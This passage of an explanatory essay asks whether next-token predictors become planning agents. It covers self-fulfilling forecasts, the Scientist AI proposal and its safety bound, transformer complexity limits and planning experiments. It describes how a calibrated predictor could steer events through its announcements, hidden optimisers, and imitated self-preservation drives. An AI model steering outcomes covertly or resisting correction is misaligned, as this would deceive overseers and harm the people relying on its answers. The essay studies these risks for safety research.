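In principle, one round of retraining is enough to correct delusions. When the model opens boxes with no information about where the prize is, it finds the prize half the time. A new model that learns to predict these games will assign a probability of 1/2 to finding the prize, as the intervention formula requires. Retraining works without telling the model the prize's location in advance, as long as someone places the prize at random and shows the model what it finds.

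Removing incoherence takes repeated retraining. In the card game, the first model opens with a diamond 1/3 of the time. If developers keep only the games it wins and train a new model on those, the share of diamond openings rises to 1/2. Each round doubles the odds of a diamond, so two more rounds raise the share to 2/3 and then 4/5. Over the three rounds, the chance of winning rises from 2/3 to 3/4, then 5/6, then 9/10.

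Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on an optimal strategy in any game with finitely many situations, moves and rounds, where the player sees the whole situation and the only reward is winning or losing at the end. When there is only one move to make, each round of retraining multiplies the probability of an action by its chance of success and rescales the results to sum to one. After k rounds,

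πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) × P(win | a)ᵏ,

so the actions with the best chance of success eventually take all the probability. For longer games, the proof works backwards from the last move. Once play after a given move is nearly optimal, the model's estimate of that move is nearly right as well.

The proof assumes that the original model gives every action some probability in every situation. An action that nobody in the data takes might never appear, and a rare one spreads slowly. If one action is a thousand times rarer than another but twice as likely to succeed, it takes ten rounds to become as common.

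The experimental results are weaker than the proof. In one experiment, a small network learned from experts who opened 15-switch padlocks. Ten digits of the code were always the same and the other five changed each game. The experts knew the whole code and never had to try again, so the network became too confident that its first attempt would work. Retraining cut the measure of this overconfidence from 1.39 to 0.18, but the rate at which the network opened the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

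The other experiment used noughts and crosses. A network learned from all 255,168 possible games and then played to win against an opponent who moved at random. Two rounds of retraining raised its average score as first player from 0.71 to 0.83, where 1 is a win and 0.5 a draw. But the measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. Douglas and colleagues point out that their theory guarantees more coherence only in the limit.

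This retraining is close to reinforcement learning because it goes beyond predicting a fixed text. The game has to supply real outcomes, and when developers keep only the wins, they select the model's outputs for their consequences. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining without outcomes doesn't help. If developers put a model's text back into the training data as though people had written it, the next model learns the same delusions from more examples.

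So even a perfect predictor of human behaviour can be a poor agent, and pretraining lacks the kind of selection that corrects the problem. This counts against step 3 for tasks with hidden information or long plans. It doesn't show that a predictor is harmless, because a deluded agent can still do damage and many tasks have little hidden information.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor might also have an incentive to influence events so that its predictions come true. Pretraining does not create this incentive, because the text it predicts is already written.

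That changes when people act on a forecast before the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the real probability of a run becomes

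f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Announcing a 30% chance of a run makes a run about 25% likely, so the forecast is too high. But announcing 10%, 60% or 90% makes a run exactly as likely as announced. The table uses the prediction loss that language models minimise to compare these three forecasts with a fourth.

| Announced chance of a run | Real chance after the announcement | Expected loss in nats |
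|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.25 |

The loss is the same for forecasts of 10% and 90%, so it gives no reason to prefer the one that probably saves the bank. A forecaster that took its own influence into account and minimised its expected loss would announce about 97%. That forecast is inaccurate, but it makes the outcome predictable enough to lower the expected loss. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the forecast with the best expected score almost never exactly matches the probabilities that result from announcing it. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to one that does match, provided the forecaster's influence is bounded. This is impossible with three or more outcomes.

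Whether a trained predictor would behave like this depends on whether training rewards its influence on events. Suppose a newspaper publishes forecasts, records what happens and trains the next model to match the observed frequency of runs. If the first forecast were 30%, later models would forecast about 25%, then 20%, and so on down towards 10%. If it were 70%, the forecasts would climb towards 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining like this leads to forecasts that are accurate once published. No model in the series is trained to cause or prevent a run, though publishing its forecast may still ruin the bank. But if the newspaper published forecasts from many different models and kept the one with the lowest loss, it would be selecting for influence and would favour the model that forecasts 97%.

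Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that when a base model has learned only from old text, its training data contain no cases in which its own answer affected the outcome. Training therefore doesn't determine what the model will do when such cases arise. It might predict what will happen given that people read its answer, or what would have happened if it had said nothing. If several answers would each come true once given, something must determine which one the model gives. Asking it to pick the one that is best for people would bring back the problem of giving an AI the right goals, which oracles (AIs that only answer questions) were supposed to avoid.

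Rubi and Johannes would prefer a "consequence-blind" oracle, one that ignores the effects of its answers. One way to encourage this is to hide a few randomly chosen answers until after the event and train the oracle only on those. But people who want a hidden answer will rephrase the question, and the oracle's other answers will influence the event. Two companies' oracles could also end up predicting each other, which would produce the same self-fulfilling forecasts. Rubi and Johannes think full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to train for it.

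### The Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that developers can build a powerful predictor that has no goals. He and his colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and the nonprofit LawZero is now developing the idea. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's principle as separating understanding, however deep, from any preference about how the world turns out.

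Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the most detailed version, but their predictor isn't an ordinary language model. They think a model that learns to write plausible continuations of human text also learns to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. This is one reason they don't start from a pretrained model.

The system learns from statements marked either as facts or as things someone said. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the data record that the website made the claim. The predictor separately estimates whether the claim is true, treating its truth as one possible explanation of why someone made it. A user can then ask what shape the Earth is, rather than what people write about it. This is meant to keep a model from giving Sydney as Australia's capital because some people do.

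Developers train the predictor to give the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from a fixed set of data. They must not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens when people use its answers. They can add records of those effects to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary evidence.

The predictor also treats its own published answers as interventions, using the same "do" as Ortega and colleagues. In the bank example, it would estimate how likely a run is for each forecast the system could announce, such as 10% or 90%. Separate software would find the forecasts that would come true if announced and choose among them by written rules that people can inspect. It would withhold any answer that raised the estimated risk of a specified harm too much. The design still requires a choice between 10% and 90%, but this software makes it instead of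 the network.

A further example shows why accuracy alone would not be enough. A number goes up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it goes up is whatever the predictor announces, between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct. The predictor could steer the number towards 10 by announcing 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, while staying perfectly calibrated. Bengio and colleagues require that training treat equivalent futures alike, and a predictor that fully satisfied this requirement could not favour 10 over −10. They acknowledge that it could still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

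Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards such coordination.

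The theorem is only as strong as those two expectations, and nobody has measured either for a real system. Coordinated errors would be rare if a neural network computed each answer separately, but it uses the same parameters for many answers. A change as simple as the single added vector that Wang and colleagues found might make a predictor underestimate a whole class of risks. Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether a hidden optimiser could form inside the network, though they argue that it would either appear in the predictor's explanations or raise the loss by deceiving.

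### Acting through the people who follow the answers

Some critics doubt that the line between predictors and agents is as sharp as the proposal needs. In the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter observed that a classifier that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the moves it rates highest. The network stays the same, and the only difference is that its output is called a move instead of a rating.

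Another participant replied that an agent's outputs depend on what people will do with them, while an oracle's depend only on what is true. Suppose a company asks for a ranking of 1,000 programs by how fast each would make its delivery robot, and says it will install whichever comes last. An agent that wanted a fast robot would reverse the order. An oracle would give the same ranking whatever the company planned to do with it.

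Because of this difference, an oracle wouldn't resist if the company changed its mind. But companies usually install the program that ranks first. The critic asked whether an oracle might exert pressure on the world when people use it in an obvious way, such as putting the code it recommends straight into a robot. In the delivery example it would, because the true answer is the program with the best results by the company's measure, even if that program makes the robot drive through people's gardens. The company and the oracle together choose an output for its expected consequences, so they form an agent whose goal came from the question.

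The proposal's supporters accept much of this. According to the 2025 paper, people could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and continually feeding it the results of each action. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a more cautious arrangement, in which separate software proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and the predictor estimates the consequences. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Bengio in April, reports that Bengio now believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be that sound in practice or arrive in time to matter. The theorem that Bengio and colleagues prove covers only the predictor's own possible misalignment, not the safety of agents built on top of it.

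## How much planning fits into predicting one token

Most of the argument so far has assumed near-perfect prediction. A trained network may never achieve it on problems that require deliberation, partly because, unlike a person, it can't stop to think before a hard token. It goes through the same number of steps for every token, whether the next word is "the" or the winning move in a chess problem.

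### A fixed number of layers

Most language models are transformers. A transformer passes each token through a stack of perhaps a hundred layers. In each layer, an operation called attention fetches information from earlier tokens, and a second operation processes that information. The last layer's output gives the probabilities for the next token.

One layer can do a huge number of calculations at once, but the layers work one after another. If every step of a computation needs the result of the step before, the whole chain has to fit within the stack of layers. A longer text, such as 300 pages of a detective novel, adds a great deal of parallel work but doesn't allow a longer chain. Layer 40 can use what layer 39 produced for earlier tokens, but layer 39 could only use what layer 38 produced, and so on down to the first layer.

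A model can extend the chain only through the text. Once a program adds a new token, the first layer can read it and the computation can continue from there. A model that is generating text can therefore write down an intermediate result and use it later. It can't do this in pretraining, because the training text's author wrote the tokens.

Some problems need fewer sequential steps than they seem to. Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups, and a text lists 1,000 swaps. Following the ball through one swap after another takes 1,000 steps. But a network could combine each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement of the cups, which leaves 500, then combine those in pairs, and so on. It can combine all the pairs in a round at the same time, so it needs only ten rounds. A million swaps would take 20. Running an arbitrary computer program is harder to shorten this way. Combining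 its steps would take a table with an entry for every possible state of the computer's memory, and a memory of 300 bits has more states than the observable universe has atoms. Nobody knows a general way to use a few dozen rounds, each with a feasible amount of work, to find a program's state after a million steps.

### What complexity theory proves

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that almost all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside a class of problems called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length. The number of gates may grow as a power of the input's length, and a gate may test whether more than half of its inputs are on. Adding, multiplying and sorting are all in TC0. The cup problem is probably not in TC0, because the number of rounds grows, though slowly, with the length of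 the list of swaps. It belongs to a class called NC1, where the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

A chain of thought removes much of this limit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) studies how a transformer's power depends on the number of tokens it may write before answering. If that number grows in proportion to the input's length, the transformer can solve the cup problem by writing down where the ball is after each swap. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, it can solve exactly the problems in P, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result. P is the set of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as some power of the input's length.

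A transformer that can write any number of tokens can imitate any computer. The usual proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine: the symbol written, the direction moved and the new internal state. To work out the next step, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's position, looks back for the last symbol written there, and applies the machine's rule. Each forward pass does a small, fixed amount of work, and the growing text serves as the memory.

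These theorems describe what a transformer could do with the right weights, which training may not find. They also depend on simplifications, as *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) points out. In one simplified model, each attention operation reads exactly one earlier token, and the transformer can't tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones. If attention averages over many tokens, which is closer to how real models work, the limit rises to TC0.

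The theorems are also hard to apply to real systems because they describe what happens as inputs grow without bound. One participant in a discussion on the blog Computational Complexity (2025) acknowledged this difficulty and remarked that even a "shallow" network has hundreds of layers. A network with 100 layers has more than enough for the 20 rounds that a million swaps require. The limit would therefore matter in the cup problem only for lists much longer than any real document, though it could matter after a few hundred steps in problems without such a shortcut.

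### The conjectures behind the limits

The proofs that transformers are inside TC0 need no unproved assumption. But the conclusion that they can't solve the cup problem for lists of every length depends on TC0 and NC1 being different, which nobody had proved by August 2026. The weaker conclusion that a chain of thought adds something follows if TC0 is smaller than P, which is a weaker assumption because NC1 lies inside P.

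AI systems have since solved several famous problems in complexity theory, but the best-known results don't settle whether circuits of fixed depth can solve the cup problem. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. His post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) mentions, among OpenAI's October releases, a proof that L = BPL, which means that random choices add no power to computers with very little memory. P versus NP was still open on December 3, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Even a proof that P and NP differ would leave open whether TC0 and NC1 do, since both classes lie inside P.

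One widely used assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, did turn out to be false. It held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a faster method in October. Some theorems about how quickly a computer can calculate attention assumed a stronger form of the hypothesis, so they are now unsupported. The results about TC0 don't use it, but experts had trusted it for decades. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. Similar caution about TC0 and NC1 seems reasonable.

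### Written steps meant for people

Human writing contains much reasoning, such as worked exercises and proofs, and a model learns some of the steps by learning to continue such text. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical work showing that some problems with many linked steps are impossible to learn from the answers alone but become learnable when the training text spells out each step. If a text includes every step, the model never has to do more than one of them in a single forward pass.

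But authors write for human readers, and leave out what those readers don't need. A shop's accounts might include the sum

3,728,415 + 1,271,585 = 5,000,000.

The first digit of the answer is 5 only because a 1 carries all the way from the last column to the first. A bookkeeper adding on paper starts at the right and handles one carry at a time. The printed answer runs from left to right, so the model has to work out every carry before it predicts the first digit. Similarly, a mathematician may write "it follows easily that" above a formula that took an hour to check. In other cases, an author might spend a page on something a network could do in one pass.

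Pretraining also doesn't reward a model for inserting missing steps. Even if a model could predict the sum above by first writing out the carries, the next token in the accounts is still 5, so putting a high probability on any other token raises the loss.

Habryka and dxu discuss a similar case in the dialogue on forward passes. A model can read only a limited stretch of text at once, so on a long problem it would help to repeat the question every few thousand tokens to keep it within that stretch. People do this in their heads and seldom write it down, so a model that imitates their writing won't learn to do it. Habryka guessed that a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach the habit.

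Habryka also observed that a writer's mind goes through many states between one word and the next. The writer may look something up, or delete a paragraph and start again. A model trained on a record of those mental states could learn to think the same way, one small change at a time. But the text records only the words the writer kept, and the model can change its own text only by adding a token at the end.

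### One-token and many-token reasoners

Habryka summed up this worry by calling language models one-token reasoners. Training shapes a one-token reasoner's computation for each token to predict that token well, whereas training a 100-token reasoner would also shape the first 99 tokens to make the hundredth come out right. People are many-token reasoners, since they learn from how a long train of thought turns out and avoid habits of thought that have led to mistakes. If a phrase tends to lead a language model into mistakes, pretraining does nothing to stop the model from writing it again.

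Dxu asked whether a two-token reasoner would just be a one-token reasoner with a larger vocabulary, in which each pair of tokens counts as one. Habryka said no, because the model would still write the first token and then condition on it. If the two tokens instead come from existing text, the loss on the pair is the sum of the two ordinary losses, so predicting pairs creates no new incentive. The incentive changes only when the model produces the first token itself and is then trained on a score for the result, as in reinforcement learning.

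Habryka described transformers as greedy, meaning that they choose each token without regard to the next. A commenter objected that sampling from the model's probabilities one token at a time produces whole texts with exactly the probabilities the model gives them. Habryka replied that the point was about what training encourages, since pretraining doesn't reward a model for steering towards tokens that are easier to predict.

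Dxu's main reply relied on AlphaZero, the game-playing program whose network learns to imitate the results of a search. During training, each search examined 800 positions before choosing a move. In actual play, the program can search far more positions and gets stronger as it does, so what the network learned from the smaller searches still works within much larger ones. Dxu expected the same of language models, and thought it very unlikely that a model could learn to reason over 2,048 tokens in a way that stopped working at greater lengths.

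Habryka agreed that this would follow if models had learned 2,048-token reasoning, but believed they had learned only one-token reasoning. The comparison with AlphaZero has a weak point here, because many tokens in ordinary text follow from grammar or the previous few words. Each of AlphaZero's training examples results from a search from a known position, so it teaches the network something about looking ahead. Chess transcripts are closer to AlphaZero's data, because each of a master's moves results from a kind of search, but they are a tiny part of human writing.

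Dxu and Habryka agreed on more than the labels suggest. Dxu accepted that a network's predictions will eventually stop improving even though adding search would still improve them. Habryka thought a single forward pass could do any task people can do if it were long enough, and admitted being surprised by how well models wrote working code without training on whole tasks. Both expected that a model able to imitate a superintelligence's writing would need something like search inside a single pass.

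### Preparing for later tokens

The label "one-token reasoner" is too strong in one respect, because a model can learn to compute something at one token that only helps it predict a later one. It can learn this because, when it mispredicts a token, training adjusts everything that contributed to the prediction, including the computations it did while reading earlier tokens.

Many transformers compute information at one token that helps mainly with predicting later ones. Suppose a story introduces "Mrs Dalgleish". While processing "Dalgleish", one part of the network records that the previous token was "Mrs". This record is of little use for predicting the next word, but when "Mrs" appears again ten pages later, another part of the network uses it to locate "Dalgleish" and predict that name.

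In 2024, Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine tested how much of this preparation language models do. They distinguished two explanations for why a model's earlier computations help with later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it is useless for the current one. In breadcrumbs, the computations that best predict the current token happen to be useful later too. To tell these apart, they trained some models "myopically", meaning errors on later tokens could not change how the model processed earlier ones. Myopic training can still produce breadcrumbs, but it doesn't reward pre-caching.

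On an artificial task designed to require preparation, ordinary training produced clear pre-caching. On natural language, small models did nearly as well with myopic training as without it, which suggests that they relied mostly on breadcrumbs. Pre-caching increased with model size. These results show that training on prediction can teach a network to prepare for the future, but not that the preparation amounts to a plan, since storing the token before "Dalgleish" is also preparation and involves no choice between courses of action.

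### The path-star experiment

A network may also fail to learn a plan that would easily fit in its layers. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows this with a puzzle that has a simple solution. Several paths lead out from a centre, like the arms of a star, and never meet. The model is given the centre, the end of one path and a list of all the connections in random order, and it has to write the route from the centre to that end.

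Suppose there are five paths, the centre is 17 and the goal is 62. The correct answer is 17, 4, 88, 31, 62. Only the step from 17 to 4 requires planning, because 17 has five neighbours and four of them lead to the wrong end. One way to find the right neighbour is to work backwards from 62. Only 31 leads to 62, only 88 leads to 31, and only 4 leads to 88.

During training, the model sees the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. To predict 88, it can look up 4 in the list and copy the number it connects to. It can predict 31 and 62 the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the trick, it could learn to work backwards only from predicting the token 4.

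That single token provides a weak training signal, because the model has to discover a whole chain of lookups at once, and if any lookup is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess. With ten candidate operations for each step, a chain of four steps has 10,000 possible combinations, and a chain of eight has 100 million. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that the time needed to learn the first step grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

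They trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2, and a Mamba model, which has a different design, on 200,000 such puzzles of a fixed shape, with labels drawn from 100 numbers. They then tested the models on new puzzles of the same shape. All of the models learned the training puzzles perfectly. On new puzzles with d paths, they were right about one time in d, as if they had picked a path at random. Training some models for up to 500 passes through the data made no difference.

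Two further tests support the explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a model a randomly chosen first step, it nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not the path led to the goal. When they trained models to write the route backwards, from the goal to the centre, even models without pretraining learned to solve the puzzle. Every step in that direction is a simple lookup. The models were capable of each lookup, but the usual order of the answer kept them from learning to chain the lookups together.

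A third test replaced the correct answer in the models' input with meaningless tokens, so that they had to predict the whole route from the puzzle alone. In most cases, this was too hard for the models to learn. On some easier puzzles, they learned to predict the whole route, including the first step. Their predictions of the later tokens became accurate earlier in training, which suggests that they were working backwards from the goal.

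In the path-star puzzle, the model fails to learn a plan at all. This is a different problem from the one in the more familiar objection to next-token prediction, that small errors accumulate. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of tokens has about an 87% chance of making at least one in 200 tokens. But such a model might still have learned a good plan, and another program could catch its mistakes and have it try again.

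The problem barely raises the average loss, because it affects only one token. With two paths and an answer of 50 tokens, a model that has learned everything except which path to choose has an average loss only 0.014 nats per token above the lowest possible, yet it chooses the wrong path half the time.

It is uncertain how far this extends to ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that models trained on novels learn to resolve a conflict from what came before it but never learn to plan the backstory in advance. They acknowledge that this is hard to test. The puzzle is unusual because nothing in its training data shows a route from the goal backwards. Real text describes many problems in both directions, and an author often announces a plan before carrying it out. The experiment shows that training on prediction can fail to find a good predictor when one exists, even if the plan required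 is only a few steps long, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in pretraining on human writing.

### Choosing a word before reaching it

The clearest example of a plan inside a language model comes from a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that its internal activity at the line break, before the model began that line, represented "rabbit" and another possible rhyme, "habit". When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for an unrelated word, it often wrote a line that led up to that word.

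This counts as planning because the model chose an end point and then selected the earlier words to reach it. The plan was a single word for the end of one line of verse. Anthropic had also trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to be an assistant after training it to predict text, so the experiment can't show that prediction alone produced the ability.

Other models don't seem to plan rhymes in this way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tests five Qwen-3 models of different sizes for two kinds of planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words leading up to that word. The models had internal mechanisms that tracked rhymes and line endings, but even the large ones didn't plan backward in poetry.

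The models did better on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) succeeded consistently. When the researchers steered models towards particular words in prose, both kinds of planning increased with size, and forward planning developed faster. This supports dxu's expectation that larger models look further ahead, but in the "accountant" example the model only has to look one word ahead.

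### How many steps ahead

Deliberation usually requires a sequence of steps, which is harder than picking a single word in advance. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) measured how many steps models could learn to plan within one forward pass. The models had to find paths through graphs designed to require a known number of internal steps. They received feedback only on their final answers, so they had to discover the intermediate steps themselves.

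Vastly larger models discovered strategies only a few steps longer than those tiny models found. Tiny transformers that Xu trained from scratch discovered strategies of up to three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after further training on the task, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with only a few examples in its prompt.

The number of layers doesn't fully explain this ceiling. Models that had learned a strategy on problems of up to five steps could apply it to problems of up to eight, so they had enough layers for the longer computation but could not learn it from final answers alone. Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument would lead us to expect this, since each additional step multiplies the number of combinations that training has to search. Xu concludes that longer strategies may have to be taught explicitly or carried out in writing.

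We can't directly infer from the numbers how many steps ahead a model can plan in other tasks. A step in one of these graphs is a single lookup, whereas a model that has learned a standard chess combination as one unit might cover several moves in one step. But a model can learn such units only for situations that resemble its training data, and general agency requires planning in unfamiliar ones.

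A model that writes out its reasoning can plan further, but each forward pass may still plan only a short way ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan* (2026) used probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity, and found only a short planning horizon while models were writing a chain of thought.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for longer plans in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model had to move through a maze one square at a time to reach a goal. It received the whole maze as text, with one token per square. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to networks of narrow passages.

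In small mazes, 97% of the model's moves were on a shortest route, but this fell to 79% in the largest ones. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first, so it could handle a subgoal. But when there was a key and no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, some of its apparent planning may come from familiar patterns.

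They then trained a probe to read the model's next ten moves from its internal activity before it made the first one. The probe identified the first move 41.5% of the time from activity recorded just before the model began its written reasoning, and 66.5% of the time from activity just after the reasoning. At best, it identified five moves in a row 7.3% of the time and seven in a row 3.8% of the time. Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, so the network contained some information about its later moves, but not much that the probe could read.

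The low figures may have explanations other than a lack of planning. In an open room, 252 equally short routes lead to a goal five squares to the right and five squares down, so a model doesn't need to choose one in advance. A probe may also miss information that the model uses. Conversely, a probe may read information that doesn't affect what the model does. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity of single layers at the positions their probes had read, the model's moves didn't change. Only altering all layers at once had an effect, and only at certain tokens.

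The probes could reconstruct a rough map of the maze with 75% accuracy before the model wrote out its reasoning, and with 60% accuracy afterwards. Plans of five or more moves also became harder to decode, although the next move became easier. This is probably because the model had written down its longer plan by then, and could look it up in the text instead of carrying it from layer to layer.

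## What training that stops short of perfect prediction produces

Real training ends with the loss well above the entropy floor. Step 4 of the argument is that training still gets close enough for a model to need deliberation, and Jan Kulveit mainly objects to this step in his reply to Yudkowsky. He accepts that predicting text is a task of unlimited difficulty, but argues that we learn little about a limited system from what its loss function would reward in the limit. For example, some people try to predict winning lottery numbers because success would make them rich, but a description of a mind that could do it would tell us nothing about those people.

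Kulveit sees prediction as a problem of allocating limited computing capacity, which a brain or a network does best by using it where it reduces error most. If a pupil always forgets to carry, a model can predict the mistakes with little computation by running the same faulty procedure, but it would waste capacity trying to predict random slips caused by a moment's distraction. Kulveit likewise expects that a clever but limited predictor, given a list of random numbers, wouldn't try to reconstruct the process that generated them if this took a lot of computation.

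In the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader defended Yudkowsky by distinguishing the minimum of the loss from its gradient, which shows how small changes to a network would raise or lower the loss. On this reading, the post is about the gradient, which can keep favouring better inference beyond the human level. But that doesn't establish step 4, because an ability that lowers the loss slightly competes for capacity with thousands of others that lower it more. Sometimes there is also no gradual path to the ability. For example, a network with half of a factoring procedure may predict prime factors no better than a network with none.

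### Encrypted rock-paper-scissors

Paul Christiano gives the example of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. (The encryption has to mix in random digits, or the player could encrypt all three moves and see which one matches.) A player who ignores the encrypted message and picks at random wins a third of the time. Christiano says that if training produces a player that wins 33% of its games, we learn nothing interesting about that player from the difficulty of perfect play.

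He designed the game so that partial progress is impossible. Most text does allow partial progress, and Christiano distinguishes two ways a model could make it. Suppose a ferry company has missed two loan payments, and someone wants to know whether it will survive the winter. They could ask the model to predict the outcome of the news story directly, or to predict the words of an analyst who works through the company's debts, fuel costs and bookings before reaching a conclusion.

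If a model gives better answers by predicting an analyst's reasoning than by forecasting directly, part of its ability comes from copying steps that people write down. Those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people. Christiano describes this as useful thinking done *via* predicting a human, whereas a direct forecast relies on thinking done *in order to* predict. He believes each method is better in some respects. A model has absorbed a lot about how news stories tend to go, which helps direct forecasts, but copying human reasoning seems the most useful method for most economically relevant work.

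Near the entropy floor, the model would have to be clever to predict the analyst, and would gain almost nothing from following the analyst's steps. But Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before that limit, so he considers the kind of thinking real models do an empirical question. The answer also matters for agency, because a model that plans by predicting people does its planning in the text, as a character whose aims a reader can see, while a model that plans in order to predict does so inside its forward passes.

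### One token in ten thousand

Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on deliberation, and a model that works out the answer saves 5 nats on that token. This is a large improvement, equivalent to raising the token's probability from about 1/150 to nearly 1. But the average loss falls by only

5 / 10,000 = 0.0005 nats per token.

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on a varied collection of text. The results correspond to a loss of roughly 2.5 nats per token. Learning to deliberate would reduce that loss by one five-thousandth.

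Making a model bigger lowers the loss far more than deliberation does. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured the loss of open models of several sizes and found that it fell in proportion to N^(−0.083), where N is the number of parameters. The paper also cites an earlier study that found an exponent of 0.076. With that smaller exponent, doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, which lowers a loss of 2.5 nats by about 0.13. By the same formula, making the model about a quarter of one per cent larger would match the entire gain from deliberation.

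This simple power law omits the entropy floor, so it can't hold indefinitely. Under the formula with a floor that Arora and Goyal quote, a 70-billion-parameter model has about 0.25 nats of excess loss, meaning loss above the floor. Failing on every deliberation token would account for only 0.0005 nats, one five-hundredth of that, so such a model could fail on all of them without a noticeable effect on its loss. But the guarantee discussed earlier, that no test can easily distinguish a hundred-token continuation from a real one, requires an excess of at most 0.0002 nats. A model that failed on all the deliberation tokens would exceed this limit, so a near-perfect predictor has to solve most of them. Even if the excess shrank with the square root of a model's size, cutting it from 0.25 to 0.0005 nats would take a model 250,000 times larger.

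Deliberation tokens can produce many corrections during training even if they account for only a small share of the loss. A trillion tokens of training text would include 100 million of them, and each wrong prediction would prompt a sizeable correction. However, many other tokens prompt corrections of the same size. Michaud and colleagues found that losses near zero were by far the most common, but that tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 7 nats) dominated the average. Some of these high-loss tokens will be things like telephone numbers and unfamiliar surnames, which no amount of thought could predict. The corrections produce an ability to deliberate only if the same change to the network improves predictions of many deliberation tokens.

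### Learning skills in order of use

Michaud and colleagues propose that a network learns separate units of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. One quantum might be a fact, and another might be the ability to continue a numbered list. In their model, training acquires quanta in order of how often they help with a prediction, and the k-th quantum helps on a fraction of tokens

pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1)).

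If each quantum saves the same amount whenever it helps, a network that has learned the first n of them has a loss above the floor of

Lₙ − L∞ ∝ n^(−α).

This would explain why the average loss falls smoothly with size even though particular abilities can appear suddenly. It would also explain why progress slows. With α at 0.083, the millionth skill helps about 1,800 times less often than the thousandth, and halving the excess loss takes more than 4,000 times as many skills.

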